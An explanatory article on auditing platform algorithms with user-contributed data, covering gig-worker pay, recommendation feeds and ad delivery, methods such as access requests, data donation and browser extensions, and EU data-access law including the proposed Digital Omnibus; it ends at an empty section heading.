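# Auditing platform algorithms with data contributed by users: gig pay, recommendations and online advertising

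## What an independent audit is and why it needs users' data

In an independent audit, people whom a platform neither employs nor commissions systematically test how its algorithm behaves. A platform is a company whose app or website uses algorithms to match, rank, price or show things to people, such as Uber, TikTok or Facebook. The auditors are mostly academics, journalists and advocacy groups, and they usually cannot see the algorithm or the company's internal data. Many therefore ask the platform's users for records of what the algorithm did in their case, such as screenshots of a driver's pay or a log of the ads that appeared in someone's feed. A user or worker who provides such records is a contributor.

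### What the algorithms decide

A driver paid a published rate per minute and mile can check a payment with a calculator. By early 2022, Uber had moved drivers in many American cities to "upfront fares", under which an algorithm sets the pay for each trip separately (dynamic pricing). According to The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), Uber named base fares, the estimated length and duration of the trip, demand at the destination and surge pricing among the factors, but did not answer when asked how the algorithm calculates the fare. Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch told the outlet that the secrecy was the real problem because it left no way to verify the pay. Uber tells drivers that they will see every fare before they accept it and can judge whether the trip is worth their time. That is useful to drivers, but it doesn't address Toh's objection,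 because the offer doesn't show how Uber calculated it or what Uber would have offered someone else.

A feed involves far more options. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes how X, formerly Twitter, fills its main timeline when a user opens it. The software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Machine-learning models predict how the user will react to each post, and these predictions determine its score. Filters before and after scoring remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last step mixes the remaining posts with advertisements. Choosing the next clip on a video service is a similar task. The result is the user's exposure, meaning what the platform showed them, as distinct from what they went on to click or watch.

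An online advertiser picks an audience for its ad, which is called ad targeting, and the platform then picks who within that audience sees it, which is called ad delivery. A job ad open to every adult in a city could therefore reach mostly men without the advertiser asking for this. Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, notes that the ads in a Facebook feed depend on what the person has clicked before and how they have interacted with other users, so two neighbours may see different ones.

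All this is hard to see from a single account because the account holder has nothing to compare it with. In an example from Consumer Reports, a woman rejected by a résumé-screening program may never learn that it let through a man with similar experience. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) point out in *Auditing Algorithms* that algorithmically chosen content keeps changing and does not last, so the evidence also disappears.

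Suppose a driver, Dana, averages $15 a trip in March and $12 in May, and suspects a pay cut. In March, half her trips were long ones at $20 and half were short ones at $10. If only a fifth of her May trips were long, her average would fall to 0.2 × $20 + 0.8 × $10 = $12 with no change in pay for either kind of trip. If the mix stayed the same and the platform cut pay for every trip by a fifth, her average would be 0.5 × $16 + 0.5 × $8, which is also $12. Dana can tell these two explanations apart if she recorded the length of each trip. But even if her records show that long trips now pay less, she can't tell from them whether demand had dropped where she drove, whether other drivers took the same cut, or what someone else would have earned for the same trip.

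If 400 drivers in Dana's city pool their records, an auditor can compare trips of the same length, at the same hour, in the same district. If pay for long trips fell from $20 to $16 for nearly everyone in the same week, Dana's own habits are not the cause. If it fell only for Dana and sixty others, the auditor can look for what those drivers have in common. A citywide slump in demand could still produce the same drop, and drivers whose pay fell may have been more willing to join. Ideally, the auditor would compare the drivers' pay with the counterfactual, which is what they would have earned in the same weeks under the old pay rule. Nobody can observe that, but a second city where demand also slumped and the pay rule didn't change might be similar enough to show whether the new rule caused the drop.

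### Who counts as independent

Algorithm audits descend from a social-science experiment, which *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces to the 1970s, when economists at the US housing department developed tests for racial discrimination by landlords. In a common later version, researchers send employers fictitious résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, say Emily or Lakisha, and count the replies. *Auditing Algorithms* proposed testing online platforms in a similar way. In a widely used definition by Metaxa and colleagues, quoted in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), the auditor repeatedly and systematically queries an algorithm with inputs and infers its hidden workings from the outputs.

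"Independent" causes more confusion, because European law uses "independent audit" for something else. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the platform chooses the auditing organisation and signs the contract with it, but may not interfere with its methods or conclusions.

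Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined reports from the first round of these audits, covering YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Professional service firms had used techniques from financial auditing, inspecting documents, interviewing managers and watching procedures at one moment in time. Methods differed considerably between reports, and Solarova and colleagues worry about auditors who depend financially on the companies they examine. They also cite an earlier finding that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who only checks that explanations exist could pass that system, but one who opens an account and watches what it shows would not.

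Classifications of audits differ on what "third-party" means. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports the convention that a first-party audit is a company's check of its own product, a second-party audit comes from a contractual partner or someone the partner hires, and a third-party audit comes from an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose. Unsolicited work by academics and journalists does not conventionally count as an audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) puts consultancies under contract to the developer in the second group and reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contract. The independent audit as defined at the start matches this stricter sense, and also what *Outsider Oversight* calls external oversight.

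The contract matters because whoever pays for an audit can set its scope. Consumer Reports describes how HireVue, which sells video-interview software, commissioned an audit after public criticism. The auditors examined one narrow hiring test, and HireVue then announced a success. An audit can be independent of the platform without being neutral. *FairFare* (2025) presents a tool that collects ride-hailing records for labour organisers, who take a side in the dispute over pay. Readers should judge such an audit as they would any other, by whether the data and method support the result.

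### Ways to run an audit

Sandvig and colleagues set out five audit designs in 2014, and most later lists are variations on theirs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), for example, lists six, because it separates queries to an official data interface from other automated collection.

An auditor can learn only part of how a platform behaves by reading its code, though the approach has a precedent. In the 1960s American Airlines built SABRE, a reservation system that later listed rival airlines' flights too. Its staff learned that travel agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and the company arranged the order to favour its own flights. In 1984 US regulators required reservation systems to give anyone who asked the criteria for the ordering and the weight of each. Modern code reveals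 much less. Sandvig and colleagues remark that no auditor will find a line that amounts to "if not white, discriminate", and that harmful behaviour may arise only when the program processes a particular set of data. X has since voluntarily published large parts of its recommendation code. Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards from the timeline through a repository of roughly 615,000 lines and recorded 13 dead ends, where the running system relies on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Even where the logic is visible, the numbers in use may not be. For example, the code scales down posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by a default factor of 0.75, but X can override that figure in the live system. An outsider also cannot confirm that the published code is the code in use.

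In a scraping audit, a program repeatedly requests pages from the platform and stores them. A journalist at The Atlantic did this to Netflix in 2014 and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film. The method suits pages that look the same to everyone. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* followed Reddit's r/popular feed for 11 months, partly because the feed was open to all and the researchers did not have to imitate users. An official data interface (an API) is a simpler way to get similar material, since programs can query it directly. But the platform decides what the interface provides, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that this may not include what an inspector needs.

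When results depend on who is using the platform, auditors can use sock puppets, which are automated or invented accounts that stand in for real users. If two puppets are identical except for stated age, and their feeds differ by more than the feeds of two identical puppets do, age is the likely cause. No other outside method gives auditors that much control. Sock puppets also let researchers study traits that real people may not want to discuss, such as HIV status or poverty. The technique is still developing; *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) puts AI agents in the role of the user. The main weakness of sock puppets is that they may not behave like real users. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) argues that without a comparison against real users, nobody can tell whether an effect found with puppets occurs outside the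 artificial set-up.

That leaves audits with real people, for which Sandvig and colleagues described two designs. In a "noninvasive user audit", people answer questions about their normal use of a platform or share records of it. In a "crowdsourced audit", hired or volunteer testers do what the researcher asks, such as running one fixed search from many countries and saving the results. Later authors tend to merge the two. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) uses "crowdsourcing" for audits with human participants generally, and Consumer Reports uses it for what is essentially a survey of normal use. The older distinction is worth keeping because it depends on who controls the inputs. Under that distinction, an audit built on contributed records of ordinary use is a noninvasive user audit, even if it is called something else.

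Sandvig and colleagues preferred crowdsourced testers to that design, and doubted that people could report accurately what a platform had done to them. They acknowledged that screenshots, saved pages and browser plug-ins would ease the problem. Some auditors have since used these tools, but most audits still rely on scraping. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 peer-reviewed platform audits published up to the end of 2024. Of these, 87 used scraping without any simulated user profile, 48 used scraping that modelled particular users, and 32 used crowdsourcing. Ten repurposed the platform's own functions, all to study advertising. Platforms themselves led three, and one examined code. These counts add up to slightly more than 176. Search was the most common subject, with 78 studies, followed by recommendation with 55 and ad delivery with 20. The review has no category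 for gig workers' pay.

### What users' records add and what they cost

Real accounts have years of history. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* lists the existing profiles, browsing histories and technical fingerprints that an algorithm reacts to and that a new puppet account lacks. Contributors can also open pages that scrapers can't reach, such as a logged-in feed or a pay statement. Pay audits have almost no alternative to workers' own records, because an invented account can't do the work, so the audits of the delivery company Shipt and of Uber used those records. Contributors can provide records as screenshots, through a browser extension (a small program that can log what a page shows) or as a data donation, in which they agree to transfer records the platform holds about them.

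Researchers have less control with contributed data than with puppet accounts. If poorer contributors get worse search results, the algorithm may treat them differently, they may search for different things, or their earlier clicks may have shaped what they now see. Because income isn't randomly assigned, researchers can't tell from the comparison alone which of these explains the difference. The two methods work well together because a puppet study can isolate a cause by varying one trait at a time, and contributed data can show whether that cause matters in real feeds.

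Contributors also choose whether to take part, which creates selection bias. Consumer Reports observes that volunteers may already hold strong opinions about the product, much like people who bother to leave ratings. A larger sample does not remove this bias, since ten thousand angry drivers are no more typical of all drivers than a hundred are. The sample must also include enough of the people the audit is about. An audit for racial discrimination with hardly any minority contributors will not detect discrimination even if it exists.

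Sandvig and colleagues expected privacy to put health and financial transactions out of reach for this kind of audit. That was too pessimistic for pay, at least, as drivers have been willing to share trip and earnings records. But the privacy concern was sound, because a log of someone's feed can reveal their politics or an illness. *FairFare* also describes the burden that researchers place on community groups when they ask them to produce and maintain data for a study.

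### Contributing data and hunting for harm

Users also investigate platforms on their own. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use this term for the ways people detect and probe harmful behaviour during normal use. Their best-known case began in 2020, when a researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter and the site's automatic preview cropped the colleague out. Other users tried more photographs and argued over one another's results. Twitter had said that it tested the tool for bias before release.

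Researchers have since organised such hunts. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, asked 23 people to look for harmful outputs, partly during a two-week diary period, and received 160 reports with evidence. The participants' experience of bias strongly guided where they looked. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, gave 17 non-technical people a tool for examining a model that rates comments as toxic. The participants reproduced known faults and found some that earlier audits had under-reported, including that the model too readily flagged slurs that marginalised communities have reclaimed.

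In these projects the users decide what to look for and judge what they find. When users contribute data instead, they supply a record, including the dull parts, and the auditor chooses the question and does the analysis. Hunting is better at finding problems that no expert thought to test for, but it doesn't show how common they are. For example, 160 reports from people who went looking for problems don't give a rate, because nobody counted the outputs that were fine. Contributed records include those outputs, so an auditor can calculate a rate, at least among the contributors. If Dana posts on a drivers' forum that her fares look low and others reply with their worst trips, they are hunting, but they would be contributing data if they each sent in every trip since March.

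## Choosing a question and a way to collect the data

The auditor has to decide what to calculate before drivers send in their trip records, because the records needed to test one complaint may be useless for testing another. A driver who says "The app is cheating me" might mean that the same trip now pays less, that the platform keeps more of what the passenger pays, or that drivers wait longer between jobs.

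### From a complaint to a number

The Colorado union behind *FairFare* started from ride-hailing drivers' general sense of unfairness. Members suspected that bonus offers were misleading, but collecting them would have meant taking screenshots before each offer expired, usually within 15 to 30 seconds and often while driving. An organiser then suggested the take rate, the share of the customer's payment that the platform keeps, because passengers had been telling drivers about fares well above what the drivers received. Calculating it requires only two amounts per ride, and an auditor may be able to look up both afterwards. However, the take rate is a narrower idea than fairness. If a fare rises from $14 to $18 and the driver's pay rises from $10 to $11, the take rate goes from 29 to 39 percent even though the driver earns more.

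Hourly pay depends on which hours count. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, audited Uber in the UK with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data. After discussing early charts with 15 drivers, they settled on four measures: hourly pay, the take rate, the share of working time spent on jobs, and the predictability of work. Uber counts working time from when a driver accepts a job until the passenger gets out. A UK employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in and available. Binns and colleagues calculated hourly pay under both definitions. For example, a driver who logs in for ten hours, spends six of them on jobs and earns $120 makes $20 an hour by Uber's definition and $12 by the tribunal's.

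A measurable question specifies a unit, a comparison, a period and the fields the data must contain. In 2020 Shipt, a grocery delivery company owned by Target, was replacing its published pay rule of $5 per order plus 7.5 percent of the order's value with an undisclosed formula. In *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, Calacci and Pentland (2022) used the order as their unit and compared the pay for each one with what the old rule would have paid. One order worth $187.55 earned the worker $14.00, but would have earned $19.07 under the old rule ($5 + 0.075 × $187.55). Auditors can rarely calculate the counterfactual this directly. It was possible here only because the old rule was public and the records included each order's value. The team also asked how many workers the change had affected. The unit for that question is the worker, so every order needs a code for the person who delivered it.

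The data should start well before the suspected change. People usually complain after the change, so an auditor often needs a method that can recover older data.

For a feed or advertising, the unit is one video or ad shown. Wu and Xian (2024), in *Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems*, note that users may begin an audit from vague perceptions and speculation. To measure an impression such as "My feed is full of diet videos", an auditor can calculate the share of diet videos among all the videos the platform showed someone in a week, then compare it with an earlier week or with other people's feeds. This requires records of every video shown, including those the person ignored.

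### Screenshots read by text recognition

Shipt's app let workers look at their past orders but not export them. Organisers had begun asking for screenshots and typing each order into a spreadsheet, which took hours because many workers had completed hundreds of orders. Calacci and Pentland built a chatbot to automate this. A worker texted a screenshot to a phone number, text-recognition software extracted the order's value, pay, tip and date, and the bot confirmed that it had read them. After ten orders, the worker could text "PAY" to receive their average pay and an estimate of their pay under the old rule. The organisers preferred this to a website because many workers had no computer. By October 2020, 201 workers had contributed 5,684 orders.

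A screenshot contains only what the app displays. Shipt's app did not show which pay rule applied to an order, so Calacci and Pentland had to infer it from the amount. The software that read the screenshots also made mistakes, such as dropping a digit and turning a $16 order into a $6 one. A platform can defeat this software by changing the screen's layout, though a person could still read the screenshots. It would do more damage by removing a field, such as the order's value, or by shortening the history that workers can view.

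### Access requests

In an access request, a contributor asks a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, including data that never appears in the app. Whether they have this right depends on where they live. Activists used such requests in OpenSchufa, a 2018 project on Germany's dominant credit-scoring system. Binns and colleagues used the method on a much larger scale, with 258 drivers who authorised Worker Info Exchange to make requests for them. The responses covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

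Each driver's response typically contained 40 to 45 files, about 35 of them tables from different parts of Uber's systems. The researchers worked out what the fields meant from Uber's own guide, compared them with weekly earnings reports, and checked their interpretation with drivers and organisers. They then built a tool to clean and join the tables, which ran on a dedicated laptop in Worker Info Exchange's office. A separate process removed names and disguised driver numbers before the researchers received the data.

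Requesting data from the platform is a lot of work for the auditor but little for the contributor, who signs a form and waits. The main weakness, as Calacci and Pentland point out, is that the data reflect what management chose to record. A company's trip table won't include what the driver spent on fuel, for example. Platforms can also respond late, leave things out or refuse. *FairFare* reports that non-compliance hampered Worker Info Exchange's earlier attempts to pool drivers' data.

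### Export files filtered on the contributor's device

Large platforms let users download much of their personal data without a written request. In *Digital trace data collection through data donation*, Boeschoten (2020) proposed that people donate these export files to research. An export can contain private messages and much else that an audit doesn't need, so *Privacy preserving local analysis of digital trace data* (2021) presented a prototype that extracted the relevant parts on the contributor's own device.

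The first widely known general tool was *OSD2F* (2022), short for Open-Source Data Donation Framework. Researchers listed the fields they wanted, and contributors could inspect the extracted items and deselect any of them. Its developers archived it in May 2024, and its GitHub page (uvacw's *OSD2F*) now directs users to a successor called Port. Port is more flexible because researchers can write their own extraction script, but a careless script can collect too much data.

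D3I's *FlowBuilder*, part of the current documentation for Port, describes the processing sequence:

1. The contributor opens a web page and selects the export file.
2. The software checks that the file is safe to process, for instance that it isn't too large.
3. It checks that the file really is an export from the expected platform, and otherwise offers another try.
4. The researchers' script extracts the fields they need and puts them in tables.
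5. The contributor looks at the tables and agrees or declines to donate them.
6. If the contributor agrees, the software sends the tables.

All the processing takes place in the contributor's browser, and according to D3I's *The Data Donation Task*, the data leave it only when the contributor clicks the consent button. During this process, Port sends status messages to its host, a research platform called Next. These include details such as the file's size and number of rows, but no personal data. Once the contributor consents, Next passes the donation to the researchers' storage. The documentation mentions ten supported platforms.

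Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026) compare Port with several alternatives in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*. The Data Donation Lab's *Data Donation Module* also filters files on the contributor's device and has a built-in questionnaire. Dona, which handles chat histories, discards the text of messages and keeps details such as their time and length. Zhao and colleagues' own system, CANDOR, lets contributors choose platforms, types of data and dates, but processes the files on a protected server. They argue that some research needs the content itself, such as studies of whether messages are supportive or hostile. Most audits of public feeds need only a link and a time, because the auditor can look up the video later.

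The export files vary by platform. In *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025) examined exports from three video platforms in late 2024. YouTube's watch history went back to the start of the account, TikTok's usually covered about six months, and Instagram's covered two weeks at most. Instagram's history also left out videos watched in its reels feed, even when the user had liked them. TikTok's did not mark which videos were ads.

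An export may also list what someone watched without listing what else the platform offered. YouTube's home page shows many thumbnails at once, but the watch history contains only the videos the user opened. TikTok plays one video at a time, so its history is closer to a record of exposure. But as *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) explains, each entry contains only a link and a start time, so researchers can't tell from it whether the video came from the main recommendation feed, a search or a friend. They also have to use the next video's start time to estimate how long someone watched, which *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found possible for most videos.

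To learn what the videos were about, researchers must look them up, and many disappear before they can. For *SILC* (2026), 100 TikTok users donated their histories for $15 each. The files contained 3.9 million different videos, but the researchers could retrieve details for only 2.65 million. The median contributor's history listed 46,600 videos, too many to check before agreeing to donate. Wedel (2026), in *Data donations*, regards it as an open question when consent can be informed if nobody can reasonably review all the data.

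Contributors have to request the file, wait for it, download it and return to the donation page. In the behavioural addiction study, 430 people signed up to donate and 203 of them never came back. Wedel describes a newer option, authorised transfer, in which contributors permit the platform to send their data straight to a research app. This removes most of these steps, but projects are only now starting to use it.

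Platforms can break this method unintentionally, because renaming a field or reorganising the file may stop the extraction script from working. Zhao and colleagues therefore keep a separate, replaceable script for each platform. If a platform removes information from the file, no script can recover it.

### Payroll-data intermediaries

The *FairFare* researchers first planned to put a QR code in each car so that passengers could report what they had paid. Drivers objected that they could lose their accounts if a passenger complained. A member of the team then found Argyle, a company that retrieves pay records from workers' accounts and, for Uber, could also supply the price the customer paid.

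A driver gives consent on the *FairFare* website and links their Uber account. Argyle retrieves the account's history and checks for new data daily, and the driver later receives a summary of their own take rates. The team obtained records of 76,625 rides from just 45 drivers, with the earliest ride in January 2017. Covering the same period with screenshots would have taken an enormous number of them. The method depends on what data each platform makes available. Lyft's data did not include passengers' prices when the team built the tool, so the analysis covered only Uber.

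Linking an account takes little time, but contributors have to trust another company with access. The *FairFare* researchers worried that Argyle might resell access to the data, and that Uber might use a court order to learn who had taken part. A platform could also block Argyle's logins or stop including the customer's price, and Argyle could change its terms. The team plans to develop its own collection method so that it no longer depends on Argyle.

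### Browser extensions and phone-based capture

A browser extension can record everything a page shows, including the posts and videos the user scrolls past. According to the University of Helsinki's *Other social media*, the Firefox extension Zeeschuimer monitors internet traffic as someone browses and saves the items that appear. In November 2023 it worked on TikTok, Twitter, LinkedIn and four other sites, though on Instagram it covered only posts. Wu and Xian propose an extension that would also log clicks, likes and follows, so that an auditor could separate what users were shown from how they reacted. They had not yet tested the design.

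Earlier projects used similar software on computers. The Markup's Citizen Browser examined Facebook. DataSkop, a German project led by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, collected YouTube recommendations and search results for six weeks before the 2021 federal election. DataSkop's software did not run on phones or tablets.

An extension can't record activity in a phone app, which is a serious gap for services that people use mainly on phones. If someone reads news on a laptop and watches short videos on a phone, even an error-free log from the laptop will misrepresent what they see. Recording also begins only at installation, and people may behave differently when they know they are being recorded. Wedel points out that export files avoid these problems, since they describe past behaviour and cover every device the person used to access the platform.

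On phones, screenshots and screen recordings can partly substitute for a browser extension. Contributors can send screenshots of the phone's own usage statistics, but these give only totals, such as the minutes spent in each app. A screen recording preserves the feed as it appeared, but it also captures any private messages that arrive during the recording, and a person or program has to extract the data from the video. A browser extension takes almost no effort from contributors once installed, but it keeps them under continuous surveillance, and an update to the website can stop it from working.

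### The same task at the same time

In a crowdsourced audit, as Sandvig and colleagues used the term, volunteers can all do the same task at the same time. For example, thirty people could stand on one corner at 6 p.m., enter the same destination in a ride-hailing app, and take a screenshot of the price without booking. Time, place and demand would be nearly identical, so differences in them couldn't easily explain why one person was quoted $14 and another $19.

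A difference between two people's quotes doesn't prove that the platform sets personal prices, because quotes may change from second to second. If every volunteer asks twice, the auditor can check whether quotes differ more between people than between one person's two requests. *FairFare* used a small version of this approach to check its data. One researcher drove for Uber, another requested the rides, and both compared what they saw in the app with Argyle's records.

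A test in which volunteers make identical requests at the same minute works less well for drivers' pay, since a platform may offer a given trip to only one driver at a time. It also doesn't show how often a difference arises in normal use. The volunteers all have to be free at that minute, and a platform could notice the burst of requests and treat them differently.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it records | Main gaps | Effort for contributors | How a platform can break it |
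|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | What the app displays, including past jobs | Hidden fields; misread text | High if there are many jobs | Change the screen or remove a field |
| Access requests | Data held in company systems, often over years | Anything the company doesn't record or disclose | Low, but with a wait | Delay, omit or refuse |
| Export files | Past activity on all devices | Often what the user was offered but didn't open | Moderate, in several steps | Change or shorten the file |
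| Payroll intermediaries | Past and new jobs and pay | Fields the platform withholds | Low, but requires trust in another company | Block logins or withhold fields |
| Browser extensions | What a web page shows, including ignored items | Phone apps; anything before installation | Low after installation | Change the website |
| Screen recordings | What appears on a phone during recording | Everything outside the recorded sessions | High | Block recording in the app |
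| Simultaneous tasks | Responses to the same request | Ordinary use; how common a difference is | High, at a fixed time | Detect and treat testers differently |

### Three worked choices

Dana wants to know whether the platform cut pay for comparable trips in May. Each record should cover one trip and give its date and time, pick-up district, distance, duration and pay without tips, plus a code for the driver. The auditor needs several months of records from before and after the change, and the same records from a city that kept the old pay rule. Extensions and simultaneous tests can't help, because they can't collect trips from March, before the change. If a payroll intermediary covers the platform, it is the best choice, since 400 drivers can supply years of trips in a few minutes each. Access requests are a good alternative where the law allows them, and they don't depend on a commercial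 intermediary. Neither is a safe choice if Dana's complaint is about the offers she turned down, because those may not appear in a pay history. Drivers would have to take screenshots of those offers, preferably while parked.

A TikTok user complains that after watching one diet video to the end, they now see little else. The unit of analysis is a video. The auditor can compare the share of diet videos in the 200 shown before that one and the 200 shown after it, then do the same for contributors who skipped their first diet video. Export files suit this question because they cover about six months and include viewing in the phone app. The auditor would use Port to extract links, start times and the search history, which helps exclude videos the person probably searched for. If TikTok deletes diet videos more often than others, the measured share will be too low, so the auditor should look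 up the links soon after each donation.

The third question is whether women see fewer job ads than men in the same city. The unit is an ad shown, and the measure is job ads as a share of all the ads each person saw, which prevents heavy users from dominating the result. The auditor needs the text and image of every ad, the time it appeared, and each contributor's age and gender from a questionnaire. Exports are a poor fit because Instagram's list gives only the advertiser's name and the time, which doesn't show whether a supermarket's ad was for a job or a product. YouTube's gives more detail but is less stable. In Karnam and colleagues' test account, 12 percent of the entries in one export were missing from a later one, and most of those were ads. A browser extension is the better choice because it can save the ads themselves, although it limits the result to what people saw on computers.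 A gap between men and women could come from ad targeting or from ad delivery. None of the three platforms' exports included the targeting criteria, and an extension can't recover them unless the page displays them. To separate the two causes, the auditor would have to place ads with a known audience.

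## The legal right to the data and platforms' power to block it

An auditor who relies on access requests or export files needs a law that makes the platform hand over the data. A browser extension can collect data without the company's cooperation, but the company can still close accounts, rewrite its pages or threaten to sue. European law gives people a strong right to a copy of their data but does much less to protect outsiders who record what a platform shows.

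### Access and portability under data protection law

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, lets anyone ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. The organisation must also explain why it uses the data and who receives it. If it makes important decisions about people entirely by automated means, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". It has one month to reply, or three if the request is complex, and the first copy is free. Under Article 12(5), it may charge a fee or refuse only if a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", and it must prove that the request is.

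The right covers what a person typed in and what the company has observed or inferred about them, such as a driver's location trail or fraud score. It doesn't cover other people's data, such as what a driver's colleagues earn, so a pay audit needs a separate request from every contributor.

Article 20, on portability, covers less data but makes them easier to use. The company must supply the data in a machine-readable format and, where technically feasible, send them directly to another organisation. The article applies only to data the person "provided", which European regulators read as including logs of someone's activity but excluding the company's inferences. It would therefore cover Dana's location history but not a score predicting which fares she accepts. Whether it covers her pay is debatable, since the platform's algorithm set the amounts.

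The UK kept both articles when it left the EU, though its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 confirms that a company only has to make a "reasonable and proportionate" search. The United States has no general federal equivalent. Some state laws help, including California's privacy act, which has covered workers since 2023, and a Colorado law that makes ride-hailing companies tell drivers what passengers paid.

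People in the EU don't currently need a privacy-related reason to make an access request. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a dentist had to give a patient a free copy of the patient's records, even though the patient wanted them for a possible malpractice claim. Workers have also used the right to gather evidence. FES, a German political foundation, calls it a "de facto discovery tool", meaning a way to get evidence from an opponent before trial. The first platform worker whom an Italian court recognised as an employee had obtained some of the evidence through an access request.

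### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

The best-known test of these rights for gig workers took place in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. Six Uber drivers asked for their personal data and for information about how the company's systems handled matching, pricing and ratings (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). Drivers brought a similar case against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. In 2021 a lower court rejected much of what the drivers sought. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with them and ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. It did not accept that drivers were abusing the right of access by organising their requests collectively.

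In a related case, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement for three of the four drivers, because nobody had heard their side and Uber could not show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overrule the software.

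These rulings help auditors because they treat collective requests as legitimate and extend disclosure beyond raw records to the reasons for a decision. They did not give anyone Uber's code or data on all its drivers. Results also came slowly. The drivers had started legal action in 2020, and in October 2023 the Amsterdam district court found that Uber had still not properly explained two of the deactivations and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

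Uber had also made ordinary access requests harder than necessary. In January 2024 the Dutch data protection authority announced a €10 million fine against the company, following complaints from French drivers. The authority found that Uber had placed its request form deep in the app, spread over several menus, and had supplied data in files that were hard to interpret. An auditor who plans to use access requests should allow months for incomplete replies and follow-up letters, and should check early whether the data includes the fields needed for the main calculation.

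### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. One amendment would let a company refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person "abuses" the right for purposes other than protecting their data. It would also lower the company's burden of proof. Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* points out that a company could also treat "overly broad and undifferentiated" requests as excessive, and predicts that employers will use this against requests that unions support. As of early December 2026, the proposal is not law.

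The original wording would seriously hinder anyone in the EU who tried to repeat an audit like the one by Binns and colleagues. Uber could refuse the drivers' requests on the grounds that a study of pay is not data protection and that a request for everything is too broad. Even if courts eventually rejected most such refusals, each driver would first have to contest their own. Drivers with the patience to do that are unlikely to be typical, so the change would shrink the sample and worsen selection bias.

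Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, who applied the proposed amendments to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. They concluded that workers would find it harder to reach the same outcomes because they might have to write narrower requests, fight refusals and pay for legal help to see the evidence. As a thought experiment from a trade union body, the study can't show how judges would read the new text. But these obstacles are plausible, since Uber and Ola had already tried to argue abuse under the stricter existing rule.

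Employers also have a legitimate complaint, because some people make access requests hoping the company will slip up and owe them compensation, or offer to withdraw a request in return for payment. The German employers' federation (BDA) argues in its *Position paper on the proposed amendments to the GDPR* (2026) that a clearly defined right with practicable procedures would prevent abuse while still protecting employees. The Commission estimates that the whole package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure doesn't show how much would come from fewer access requests.

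A rule against extortion doesn't have to depend on whether a requester's purpose is data protection. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities welcomed a clearer definition of abuse in a joint opinion in February 2026, but wanted it to depend on abusive intention instead, because the GDPR protects other fundamental rights as well. A more practical objection, published on the constitutional scholarship site Verfassungsblog (2025), is that a company cannot know a requester's true intention. This also applies to a test of abusive intention, but if the company has to prove the intention, uncertainty favours the requester.

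The governments of the member states moved in this direction in a June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), which replaced the test of purpose with an "abusive intention" that the company must demonstrate. Most audits would be safe under that wording, but the draft's examples of abuse include requests made with the intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A platform already in court over pay would probably try to apply that to its drivers' requests, although gathering evidence for a case is different from disrupting it.

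The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that negotiations with Parliament can begin only once Parliament has settled its own position, and Turki found that Parliament was still discussing it in mid-November. Parliament seems unlikely to be more permissive than the governments. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a committee draft from June that largely preserves safeguards for people's data rights. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the Commission's version would let companies delay, refuse or charge for requests. Even a delay can make a pay audit too late for a round of pay negotiations.

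### Newer rights for platform workers and users

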